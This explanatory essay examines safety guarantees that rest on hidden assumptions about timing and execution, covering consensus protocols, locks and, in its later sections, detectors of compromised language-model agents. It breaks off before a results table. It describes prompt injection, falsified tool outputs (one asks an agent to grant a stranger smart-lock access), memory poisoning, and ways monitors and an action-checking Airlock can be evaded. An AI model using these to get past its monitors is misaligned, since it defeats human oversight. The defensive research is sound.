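# Safety defenses whose guarantees rest on hidden assumptions about execution conditions

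## What a safety guarantee assumes about how a system runs

A safety defense is any mechanism meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a program that spots compromised AI agents or a method for keeping training data private. Engineers justify a defense with a proof or test results, but both depend on the system running in a particular way. Simpler checks have the same limit. A teacher checking that all forty children are on two coaches, counting one coach after the other, can rely on the total only if nobody changes coaches during the count. A child who moves from the first coach to the second between the two counts is counted twice. If another child has stayed behind at the museum, the total is still forty, and the coaches leave without that child.

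A system whose parts do not share a clock cannot count on recording all their states at the same instant. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows the errors this can cause, using two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the first process while it holds the token, and then records the channel while the token is in transit, the combined record shows two tokens. If the observer records the empty channel first and the sender only after the token has left, the record shows none. The paper's algorithm avoids these errors without halting the system. Each process sends a marker message down its channels to separate the messages sent before its recording from those sent after. It works provided that the channels lose nothing, keep messages in order and deliver them in finite time. The paper states these assumptions, which are easier to meet than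 the assumption that the system stands still while it is recorded.

### Guarantees and load-bearing assumptions

A guarantee is a claim, backed by a proof or test results, that a defense delivers a stated property. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the guarantee to carry over from the model or test to the deployed system. Execution conditions describe how a system runs: its timing, message order, who takes part and who can reach whom, number format, request batching, random seeds and settings. The teacher guarantees a correct total, assuming one execution condition, that the children stay in their seats.

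A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would break the guarantee or substantially weaken it. The term comes from assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for the US Army's long-range plans. The RAND report *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) called an assumption "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organization's plans. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name changed the word to "load-bearing" and distinguished it from "vulnerable". If you plan a dinner for two, your guest's availability is load-bearing whoever the guest is. That assumption is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly solid if it is for your spouse's birthday. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable are the ones that produce nasty surprises.

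### From the model to the deployed system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the job of an assumption into one line. They study cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery such as cars and robots, but nothing in the line depends on the machinery:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". On the left, m is the model of the system that engineers reason about, and x is the set of artifacts they use before deployment, such as training data, calibration logs or a pretrained network. Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, a property that is either true or false of m and x. A theorem prover can establish it before anyone has built the system. On the right, w is the real system, e is the environment it operates in (weather, network delay, human behavior), and G is the operational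 guarantee, a falsifiable statement about w and e. A is the assumption, and u = (w, e, m, x). The formula means that if the model and its artifacts satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world, then the deployed system satisfies the operational guarantee.

A has to cover the whole bundle because it compares the two sides. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", the assumption that the data a system receives in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate its model. Checking this assumption requires looking at both the training data and the deployed system. When it fails, a monitor that relies on it may keep reporting 95 percent confidence even though the figure is no longer meaningful. The scheme also applies to guarantees based on tests, with m as the test setup and Ĝ as the result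 measured there.

The formula implies that G holds if A holds, but if A fails, the deployed system may either lose the property or keep it. Li and colleagues define an assumption in their prose as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but their formula makes A only a sufficient one. A mathematician may adopt an assumption just because it shortens the proof. To learn whether the guarantee depends on it, someone has to analyze what happens without it, or violate it deliberately and measure the result.

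Li and colleagues also reviewed what researchers in their field wrote in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. They marked every passage that claimed a guarantee or set a condition for one, including conditions introduced by phrases such as "provided that", and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags. Properties of the chosen mathematical representation made up 35.5 percent of all tags, and the model's fidelity to the real system made up 14.3 percent. Sensing, perception, timing, the regularity of neural networks and human behavior each made up less than 6 percent. Yet safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27 percent, and even a car with a good controller is unsafe if it fails to detect an obstacle.

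Yang and Ozay are an exception in the corpus because they state an assumption that an engineer can check against a real sensor. They proved a controller safe on condition that no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any window of a set length. The survey's low counts for timing and human behavior call for some caution, since Li and colleagues left out research on real-time scheduling and on human interaction with such systems. Their broad "abstraction" tag may also include some narrower assumptions, and some papers may have left an assumption unstated because of a page limit rather than an oversight.

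There is less evidence on AI companies, but it supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for whether a company clearly outlines the assumptions its safety measures depend on. One framework scored 50 percent on this criterion. Its developer acknowledged that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, requires many assumptions, but did not specify them.

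### How an assumption gets hidden

An assumption can go unnoticed because nobody wrote it down, because people cite the result without mentioning it, or because the test setup happens to satisfy it.

Google DeepMind left some conditions unstated in the safety case it published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers report that they could not establish which system the argument covered. "The model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model together with long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The claim applied to "internal deployment" at Google, which has about 185,000 employees, but the company did not describe which teams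 would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. Any of these details could change the result. For example, a model with memory and tools may be able to do things that the language model alone cannot. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may well have a fuller description internally.

The history of seL4 shows how a stated assumption gets lost. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its developers proved that its code meets its specification. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) stated the main assumptions in their abstract, namely that the compiler, assembly code and hardware all work correctly. In a later presentation, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick challenges the inference from "I have downloaded seL4" to "I have a verified kernel", because the developers have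 not verified every configuration and the proofs have assumptions and a limited scope. Dewar described the same loss inside organizations. After a plan succeeds, its assumptions become part of standard procedure, and eventually nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them.

The hardest assumptions to notice are in the test harness, the software that sets up tasks, runs an AI system on them and scores the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a computer, under six settings that differed only in their limits on computing resources. Under the strictest setting, which killed a task's environment the moment it exceeded its allotment, 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure problems. With no limit, 0.5 percent did, and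 the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting. Up to about three times the allotment, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the model succeed with heavier methods, such as installing large software libraries, so the limit changed what the benchmark measured. The benchmark tests ability rather than safety, but an evaluator who used tight limits to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack could underrate the same model running on a bigger machine.

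An execution condition can affect some measures more than others. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. The tokens (units of text) used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, while a model's pass rate differed by no more than 8 percentage points. The problem can be fixed once it is known. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0.

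*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, traces the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, converted decimal numbers to integers, and a number too large for the integer format would shut the unit down. To limit the computer's workload, engineers protected only four of the seven variables that carried this risk, reasoning that physical limits or wide margins would keep the other three small enough. In flight, one of those three grew too large, and the active unit and its backup, which ran the same software, both stopped about 37 seconds after ignition. The project partners had agreed to leave those three unprotected, but the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured" this decision from outside reviewers. The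 unit's specification included neither Ariane 5's trajectory nor the limits within which the software worked, and simulations of complete flights used a software stand-in instead of the real unit. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

Every guarantee has assumptions, so pointing them out is not a criticism. The seL4 developers write in *What the Proofs Assume* that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because an exhaustive list reduces what users must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific points. They list one assumption that they know to be false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the model omits timing. Listing this assumption lets users guard against timing leaks by other means, which they would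 have no reason to do if they had heard only that seL4 provably keeps secrets.

A guarantee is at fault when it leaves an assumption unstated or untested, not merely because it has assumptions. Stating them is not enough, since readers forget them and no list comes with a proof that it is complete. The seL4 developers, for example, ask readers to trust that they found all the necessary conditions for the part of their argument that concerns virtual memory. But the list need not be endless. Dewar noted that a significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them of the order of "The sun will rise tomorrow". The assumptions worth testing are those that the guarantee depends on heavily and that could plausibly fail.

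### Execution conditions and attackers

A defense can rest on assumptions about the attacker as well as about how the system runs. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies one of each behind earlier defenses for multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents exchange messages, share state or delegate work. The first is that attacks show up as openly malicious text, and a subtler attacker can avoid writing any. The second is that all the agents run in step, which can stop being true without an attacker if an engineer switches to a different scheduling framework. This suggests, as a rough test, that a condition is an execution condition if it can fail while everyone behaves well, because a network slows down or somebody changes a setting.

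The test works less cleanly when an attacker can alter the run. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) proved, under seven numbered assumptions, that even a hostile AI agent cannot break an agreed constraint such as a spending limit. A program called the Airlock carries out a requested action only after checking a proof that the action respects the constraint. One of the assumptions is that the agent can act only through the Airlock. If the agent also has its own access to a mailbox, it can delete messages while one of the Airlock's tools is reading them. The tool's record may then no longer match the mailbox, and the guarantee lapses for the same reason as the teacher's headcount, although here the change is deliberate.

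Long conversations are another mixed case. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a system can look safe in single-turn tests and fail when an attacker spreads a harmful goal over many harmless-looking turns. This attack depends on both the attacker's skill and whether the system carries earlier turns forward, which is an execution condition. When evaluators fix a list of attacks before testing a defense, the test harness also determines the attacker's skill.

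Requiring agents to run in step means requiring them to run synchronously. A multi-agent system is synchronous when its agents work in shared rounds, each using the messages that its neighbors sent in the previous round. It is asynchronous when each agent starts as soon as its own task is ready, so one may run several times while another sits idle. Formal models in distributed computing define the same terms by message delay. In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known time limit. In an asynchronous system, delay has no known limit, so a waiting process cannot tell a slow message from one that will never come.

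## Consensus protocols and locks that depend on message timing

Researchers in distributed computing have studied timing assumptions since the early 1980s, mostly through the consensus problem, in which several machines must agree on one value even though some of them may fail. For example, banks that keep copies of a shared ledger need every copy to list the same payments in the same order. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) gives a standard version of the problem. Each machine starts with a value and exchanges messages with the others. All the correct machines must then make a final decision on the same value, and if every machine started with the same value, they must decide on that one. A faulty machine may crash, fail to send or receive some messages, or behave arbitrarily, even maliciously. Arbitrary behavior is called a Byzantine fault.

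### Three timing models

In the synchronous model, message delay has a known limit, written Δ, which designers can build into the protocol as a timeout. The asynchronous model guarantees that messages between correct machines eventually arrive, but sets no limit on the delay, which could be a second or a month.

Dwork and colleagues introduced partial synchrony, a model between synchrony and asynchrony. In one version, message delay has a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time (GST). In *SoK*, a survey of consensus protocols for the Ethereum blockchain, Saraswat and Nag (2025) give a formula for the second version: a message sent at time T arrives no later than max(T, GST) + Δ, where Δ is the known limit.

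The effect of a timing failure on a protocol depends on whether it damages safety or liveness. Safety means that the system never decides anything wrong, so no two correct machines ever decide differently. Liveness means that the system eventually decides something. A useful protocol needs both, since a system can be safe by never deciding, or live by having every machine immediately pick its own value.

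The asynchronous model puts liveness at risk. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that every deterministic asynchronous consensus protocol (one that makes no random choices) may run forever, even if only one process is faulty.

Under partial synchrony, liveness has to wait until the network settles down, but a correct protocol must be safe however badly the network behaves. Dwork and colleagues show this by contradiction. Suppose a protocol solves consensus whenever the delay limit holds from some moment onward, and suppose that two correct machines disagree at noon, before the limit holds. The network could still recover at one o'clock. The protocol would then have failed in a run where it was supposed to work, which contradicts the assumption that it solves consensus.

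A synchronous protocol has no such protection. If a message exceeds the limit, even safety may fail. In return, synchronous protocols can tolerate more faults, as Dwork and colleagues show in their comparison of the best possible deterministic protocols:

| Timing model | Crashes tolerated | Byzantine faults tolerated, with signed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Any number | Any number |
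| Partially synchronous | Fewer than half the machines | Fewer than a third |
| Asynchronous | None | None |

### A message that arrives half a second late

Suppose four machines must decide whether to allow or block a payment. Machines 1 and 2 are in one data center and start with "allow". Machines 3 and 4 are in another and start with "block". Under their protocol, each machine sends its value to all the others and waits one second. It assumes that any machine it has not heard from has crashed, and adopts the value of the lowest-numbered machine that remains. If messages always take less than a second, and machines crash only before sending anything, all the survivors have the same information and make the same choice. (Real synchronous protocols use several rounds, to cope with a machine that crashes halfway through sending.)

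One day the link between the data centers slows down, and messages across it take 1.5 seconds.

- At 0 seconds, every machine sends its value.
- At 0.1 seconds, machines 1 and 2 have heard from each other, and so have machines 3 and 4.
- At 1 second, the timeout expires. Machines 1 and 2 conclude that the other two have crashed, and decide to allow the payment. Machines 3 and 4 draw the same conclusion about machines 1 and 2, and decide to block it.
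- At 1.5 seconds, the missing messages arrive, too late to change either decision.

The designer of a consensus protocol could define a machine as faulty if its messages take longer than a second. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the limit is too low, all the machines may soon count as faulty, and that a consensus guarantee does not require faulty machines to agree with anyone. The guarantee could then hold without ensuring any agreement, even though every machine followed the protocol and the network lost no messages.

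Attackers can also exploit a protocol's reliance on message timing. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) warned that two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, relied on synchrony for correctness. An attacker could compromise safety by slowing down honest machines until the others expelled them as faulty. Slowing a machine down is generally easier than taking it over.

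A two-second timeout would have prevented the payment system's failure in this case, but not if the delay had been 2.5 seconds. Changing what a machine may do when the timeout expires is a better fix. If each machine needed matching values from three of the four machines, including itself, before deciding, neither pair could decide alone, but the system might never reach a decision.

### How PBFT stays safe and can still stop

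Castro and Liskov made this trade in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a protocol that runs a service, such as a file system, on several machines called replicas. PBFT needs at least 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine ones. A leader assigns each request a sequence number, and the replicas then exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that they have the same request under the same number. A replica carries out the request only after 2f + 1 replicas, possibly including itself, have committed to it.

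With f = 1, there are four replicas, and three must commit. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at most one of which is faulty. So if three replicas committed to each of two different requests for the same sequence number, at least one honest replica would have committed to both, which the protocol forbids. When the leader changes, the replicas pass on signed evidence of what they had already agreed, so the argument still holds under the new leader. The argument doesn't depend on clocks, so no delay can make honest replicas disagree.

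The replicas use timers because the leader may crash. If a request takes too long, they vote to move to the next leader in a fixed rotation, a step called a view change. A timeout that expires too early therefore delays the system but does not cause a wrong decision. After each failed attempt the replicas double the timeout, so it should eventually exceed the network's real delay. Castro and Liskov guarantee liveness as long as delays do not keep growing faster than the timeout indefinitely. They considered this likely in any real system where network faults are eventually repaired.

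Castro and Liskov stated this condition clearly, but only in the body of the paper. The abstract says that the algorithm "works in asynchronous environments like the Internet", which is true of its safety but not of its liveness. In the paper's best-known measurement, a file system built on PBFT ran only 3 percent slower than a standard one without replication, but the software did not yet include view changes. Castro and Liskov argued, reasonably, that this omission did not affect the accuracy of their speed measurements. However, those measurements give no evidence about how PBFT performs when a leader fails or the network stalls.

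*The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols* (Miller, Xia and colleagues, 2016) tests a leader-based consensus protocol with one crashed replica and a network that delays messages but never loses them. Whenever a working replica is about to become leader, the network holds back the messages it needs to take over, so the other replicas time out and move on to the next leader. When the crashed replica's turn comes, the network delivers everything quickly, but the protocol can't make progress because its leader is down.

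Miller and colleagues built a program that intercepted and delayed the view-change messages sent to each new leader, and ran it against a 1,200-line Python implementation of PBFT. The replicas got stuck in a loop, requesting view changes that never succeeded. The loop continues only if the delays grow along with the doubling timeout, which violates the condition that Castro and Liskov had set. The experiment therefore does not refute their proof, and Miller and colleagues call the failure "unsurprising".

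Their other objection applies even when the condition holds. Suppose the network is down for 64 seconds and recovers just as the crashed replica's turn as leader begins. By then the timeout has grown to 128 seconds, so the replicas wait that long for a crashed leader even though the network is working again.

HoneyBadgerBFT uses no timers and moves forward whenever messages arrive. Each node proposes a random, encrypted batch of transactions, and the nodes then agree on which batches to include. They decrypt the batches only afterwards, so an attacker cannot pick out particular transactions to exclude. The protocol gets around the 1982 impossibility result by using random numbers that the nodes generate jointly and an attacker cannot predict. The chance that a vote on a batch remains undecided shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

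HoneyBadgerBFT processed more than 20,000 transactions per second on networks of up to 40 nodes, and more than 1,500 on a network of 104, using Amazon cloud machines on five continents. Miller and colleagues also ran it over Tor, an anonymity network that passes each message through a chain of volunteers' computers. In one run with eight nodes, the average message took 12 seconds and one took 316 seconds. The protocol worked over Tor without any change to its settings, and reached over 800 transactions per second in the best run.

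That is good evidence that HoneyBadgerBFT tolerates irregular delays, although Miller and colleagues did not report running it against the schedule that stopped PBFT. For that case they rely on their proof, which assumes that nodes have unlimited memory for waiting messages. A real system could add memory whenever a node runs low, but the prototype did not yet do this. The proof also assumes that nodes have secret keys before they start, either from a trusted party or from a key-generation protocol, and every such protocol the researchers knew of relied on timing assumptions. Those assumptions have to hold only during setup, but a protocol advertised as independent of network timing may still depend on it then.

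Removing the timers also made protocols slower. In *Falcon*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured delays of 3.1 to 8.3 seconds per transaction for HoneyBadgerBFT on 16 nodes. Their own asynchronous protocol took 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, largely because it can skip the agreement stage when conditions are good. Avoiding long delays is therefore a weaker reason to choose PBFT now than it was in 2016.

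### The Redlock dispute

Locks raise the timing problem in ordinary software. A lock is meant to ensure that only one program at a time works on a shared resource, such as a file. If a program crashed while holding a permanent lock, the others would wait forever, so lock services usually grant a lease, which expires after a set time. Expiry lets the other programs proceed after a crash (liveness), but the guarantee that only one program works on the resource at a time (safety) then depends on timing.

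Kleppmann (2016) showed how a lease can fail. Client 1 obtains the lease on a file and then freezes, perhaps because its language runtime has paused it to free memory. Such pauses are usually short, but some have lasted several minutes. The lease expires, and client 2 obtains it and writes to the file. Client 1 then resumes as if no time had passed and writes to the file too. The database HBase used to have this bug.

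Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because client 1 may pause between the check and the write. Preventing pauses is not enough either, because the network can delay the write request itself. In one GitHub incident, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases every time the service grants the lock. Client 1 receives 33 and client 2 receives 34, and each sends its number with its write. Once the storage server has processed a write with 34, it rejects client 1's late write with 33. This check doesn't depend on a clock or on why the request was late. But the server can reject 33 only after it has received 34. If client 2 has read the file but not yet written to it, client 1's late write still succeeds, and client 2 may then overwrite it based on the earlier read. This is a reason to follow Kleppmann's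 advice to use tokens for every access, including reads.

Kleppmann mainly criticized Redlock, a locking algorithm for the data store Redis. A client using Redlock requests the lock from several independent Redis servers, typically five, and holds it if a majority agree. Any two majorities of five share at least one server, much as PBFT's groups share an honest replica. But the shared server prevents a second grant only while it keeps a record of the first, and in Redlock that depends on its clock. Suppose client 1 obtains the lock from servers A, B and C. C's clock then jumps forward, so the lock expires early on C. Client 2 obtains the lock from C, D and E, and both clients now have a majority for the same lock.

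In a second scenario, client 1 pauses while the servers' replies are in transit. By the time it resumes and reads them, the lease has expired and client 2 has the lock. Kleppmann concluded that Redlock is safe only if network delays, pauses and clock errors all have known limits that are small compared with the lease duration. Redlock also had no way to produce fencing tokens.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis and designer of Redlock, replied the next day under his pen name, antirez (2016). He pointed out that a Redlock client checks the time before requesting the lock and again after obtaining a majority, and gives up the lock if too much time has passed. In Kleppmann's second scenario, client 1 would therefore wake up, check the time and discard the lock, so a slow reply alone does not break Redlock. A pause after the second check can still break it, but antirez noted that this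 is true of every lock that expires automatically. The developers of etcd, a data store built on a consensus protocol, make the same point about leases and provide two small programs that reproduce the fault and fix it with fencing.

He also doubted that fencing was realistic. It requires a storage server that can compare tokens and refuse old ones, and if the server can do that, it is not clear why anyone needs a strong lock. People often use locks because the resource has no such protection, for example when the "write" is a call to another company's service or the movement of a physical object. He seems right that fencing cannot be used in these cases, but this also means that a lease cannot fully protect those resources.

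Antirez agreed that Redis should switch to a clock that does not jump when somebody resets the system time. He argued that Redlock would then need only processes that can measure a few seconds to within, say, 10 percent, and he was confident that ordinary computers can do this. Kleppmann acknowledged that the reply made some good points but stood by his conclusions.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides accepted that Redlock's safety depends on reasonably accurate clocks. In Dewar's terms, they agreed that the assumption was load-bearing but disagreed about whether it was vulnerable. More argument could not settle that disagreement, and both mentioned testing the algorithm with Jepsen, a tool that deliberately causes faults in databases.

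How much a lock failure matters depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguished locks that only save work, where a failure might send a customer the same email twice, from locks that protect correctness, where a failure might corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a page on Sanfilippo's website, now similarly describes Redlock as reasonable for most applications but recommends a consensus system or fencing wherever a lock failure would be catastrophic.

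### Why the field names its timing model

After 1982, researchers who presented a deterministic consensus protocol that always finishes had to state the timing condition that made this possible. That condition also determines how many machines a system needs, which affects its cost. Partial synchrony then gave engineers a condition that real networks could plausibly meet. In 2007, the distributed computing conference DISC announced a prize for the 1988 paper on partial synchrony, and the prize citation credited the paper with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems".

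Papers now routinely state the model they assume. Dai and colleagues, for instance, specify that their network has no limit on message delay, that an attacker may delay and reorder messages but must eventually deliver them, and that fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine. Recent papers also treat timing as a matter of degree.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) examines how to identify who is to blame when a system stalls. If two honest machines have conflicting records, the attackers must have signed contradictory messages, which serve as evidence. After a stall, the only sign may be that some machines sent no messages, and a silent machine may be an attacker or the victim of a slow network. The paper defines x as the largest share of any sufficiently long period during which messages may exceed the delay limit. It proves that a protocol can reliably identify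 attackers after a stall, without accusing an honest machine, only if x is below one half and attackers control fewer than half the machines.

In this method, each machine records which machines it blames whenever progress fails. When the network is working, a majority never blames an honest machine. If the network works more than half the time, a machine that the majority blames more than half the time must therefore be an attacker. The full method adds steps to catch attackers who spread the blame among themselves. These results matter for Ethereum, which already fines validators that stay inactive while the chain is failing to finalize new blocks. Before these results, that rule had no such theory behind it.

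Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, relax the assumption that an attacker controls the order of messages. They knew of asynchronous protocols that had run for long periods on commercial networks without stalling, even though they lacked the random numbers that theory requires. They attribute this to the impossibility proof's reliance on an attacker who arranges messages in the worst possible order, which rarely happens on real networks. In their model, delays remain unlimited but the order is random. At each step the network picks a sender and a receiver at random and delivers the oldest message waiting between them. Picking pairs of machines rather than individual messages prevents an attacker from gaining influence by flooding the network.

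When messages arrive in random order, a deterministic protocol with n = 3f + 1 machines can finish with probability 1. If the order is not random, the protocol may stall, but it will not decide wrongly. Danezis and colleagues also present a protocol that needs only 2f + 1 machines, fewer than partial synchrony allows. It always finishes, but it is safe only with high probability, and that safety depends on the random order. An attacker who could hold back messages on chosen links, as Miller and colleagues did to PBFT, might therefore get honest machines to make conflicting decisions.

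## Detectors of compromised agents that expect synchronized rounds

A compromised agent in a team of language models resembles a Byzantine machine in a consensus protocol, because it can send the others plausible but false messages, which they may believe and repeat. An attacker might compromise the agent by planting instructions in its prompt (prompt injection), falsifying the output of a tool it uses, or inserting false entries into its memory. Consensus protocols tolerate a limited number of such members without needing to identify them. Designers of multi-agent systems more often try to find the compromised agents and cut them off. Two detectors built for this, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, rely on agents working in shared rounds.

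### One graph per round

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, represent a multi-agent system as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each channel from one agent to another is a directed edge. The agents discuss a question over several rounds, and within a round an agent runs only after every agent that sends it messages has finished. At the end of the round, the detector has a fresh output from every agent and processes it in four steps:

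1. A text-embedding model converts each agent's output, along with its earlier outputs, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The detector embeds the messages sent along each edge and merges them into one embedding per edge, ignoring their order.
3. A graph neural network (GNN) combines each node's embedding with those of the agents that send it messages. Each such update is a layer, and after several layers a node's embedding reflects agents several steps away.
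4. A classifier turns the final embedding into a probability that the agent is compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing edges of every agent it flags, so the next round starts without their messages.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on simulated conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. They define attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly. In one test, agents running GPT-4o-mini in a chain answered commonsense questions from the CSQA dataset. The rate was 29 percent before the discussion. After three rounds it was 46 percent without a defense and 27.5 percent with G-Safeguard. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in a group of 65, where it reduced the rate from 51 to 12 percent. However, when the attack came through tools and the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was higher with G-Safeguard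 than without it in all four topologies tested.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, removed the need for examples of known attackers. Their detector gives each agent three embeddings: one of its own output, one averaged over its neighbors, and one averaged over the whole system. A small neural network combines the three. Miao and colleagues trained it only on attack-free runs, adding random noise to some agents' embeddings to create artificial suspects. The network learned to place honest agents close together and the noisy ones far away. In use, BlindGuard gives each agent a suspicion score:

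s(vᵢ) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the combined embedding of agent vᵢ, N is the number of agents, and sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. An agent's score is higher when it resembles the others less.

BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores, because every test had exactly three compromised agents. An operator would not normally know this number. When Miao and colleagues let the detector flag only two agents, the attack success rate on one set of questions rose by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the topology. They also tried a fixed cutoff, which does not require knowing the number of compromised agents, and the results ranged from slightly better than flagging three agents to about 6 points worse.

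### What changes when the rounds disappear

An asynchronous system may never reach a moment when every agent has just finished a task. Suppose a coordinator assigns work to two programmers and a reviewer, all language-model agents. After ten minutes, the first programmer has finished three tasks, the second is still on its first, and the reviewer has commented on code that the first programmer has since replaced. A monitor that builds its graph at that point has three outputs from one agent, none from another, and an outdated review.

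The monitor could wait for the second programmer to restore the rounds, but a compromised agent could keep working in the meantime unless everyone else also stopped. Or the monitor could fill the gap with an old or empty embedding, but the GNN would then receive a graph unlike those it was trained on. In BlindGuard, the gap would also distort the averages and the comparisons between agents. An honest agent might then get a high score just because it had reached a later stage of the work.

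G-Safeguard can merge any number of messages on an edge, and Wang and colleagues allow edges to change between rounds. But it still needs a current-round output from every node, and it cannot tell a stale message from a fresh one because its merging step ignores order. The assumption of rounds is easy to miss because Wang and colleagues present it as a description of how multi-agent systems work rather than as a condition of their results.

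Xu and colleagues base their criticism of this assumption partly on research into a different problem. In *Graph Neural Networks Gone Hogwild*, Solodova, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied GNNs in which each node is a separate device, such as a robot in a swarm, that does its own share of the calculation. In a standard GNN, all nodes must finish one layer before any starts the next. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, also identifies this as the standard assumption. A node that runs ahead mixes values from different layers, so the network no longer performs the calculation it learned in training.

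A small example shows how much the order of updates can matter. Nodes A, B and C stand in a line and start with the values 1, 0 and 0. Each node updates twice, each time replacing its value with the sum of its own and its neighbors' values.

| Order of updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together, twice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A twice, then B twice, then C twice | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The inputs and the rule are the same, but C goes from the lowest value to the highest. A classifier that flags high values would now flag a different node.

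Solodova and colleagues simulated this effect on two common types of GNN. In one task, information from the first node of a 100-node chain had to reach all the others. Asynchronous updates reduced accuracy by 39 percentage points for one type and 7 for the other. In a node-counting task, they raised the error by at least 250 percentage points for both. These figures come from ten test items and one trained network of each type, and both types already performed poorly on these tasks with synchronous updates.

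A less common class of GNN lost less than 0.1 percent. Instead of running a fixed number of layers, these networks keep updating until their values settle. In one family of them, the update function F brings any two sets of values h and h′ closer together:

‖F(h) − F(h′)‖ ≤ μ‖h − h′‖, with 0 < μ < 1

The values can therefore settle in only one place, whatever the order of the updates. The proof requires some limit on how long a node goes without updating and on how old its information can be. This resembles the version of partial synchrony in which a delay limit exists but is unknown.

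These results carry over only partly to detectors of compromised agents. G-Safeguard collects the agents' texts and then runs the whole GNN, so its layers stay synchronized even when the agents do not. Asynchrony instead changes the GNN's input, and a GNN that tolerates updates in any order would still lack the second programmer's output. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as an explicit demonstration that graph-based models "fundamentally fail" in asynchronous systems, which is more than it shows. They directly tested the separate question of whether a central detector fails.

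### The synchronous and asynchronous comparison

Xu and colleagues compared G-Safeguard and BlindGuard with their own detector, AcMAS, in five attack scenarios:

- Two scenarios used stealthy prompt injection, one on CSQA and the other on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The injected text imitated the style of harmless input.
- One used false tool outputs from a dataset called InjecAgent. In one example, a search for a note about a budget returns a request to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock.
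- Two used poisoned memories, on PoisonRAG and on HotPotQA, whose questions require several linked facts. One planted entry moves Groundhog Day to March 15.

All agents in the main comparison ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Xu and colleagues varied the share of compromised agents from 0 to 40 percent and ran each scenario both synchronously and asynchronously.

AcMAS uses neither the agents' texts nor the graph. It uses activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it produces text. From attack-free runs, Xu and colleagues first calculate an average activation, μ, which serves as a prototype of normal reasoning. When an agent finishes a response, AcMAS takes the activation h from the model's last layer and measures how far its direction departs from the prototype:

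δ = 1 − ⟨h/‖h‖, μ⟩

If δ exceeds 0.12, AcMAS flags the agent. It then moves the activation back toward the prototype and has the model regenerate its response, so the agent can stay in the system. The check covers one agent at a time, and its formula has no term for neighbors or rounds.

The main measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged agents that really are compromised) with recall (the share of compromised agents that the detector flags). The false positive rate is the share of honest agents that it flags. These are the means over the five scenarios, calculated from the paper's detailed results:

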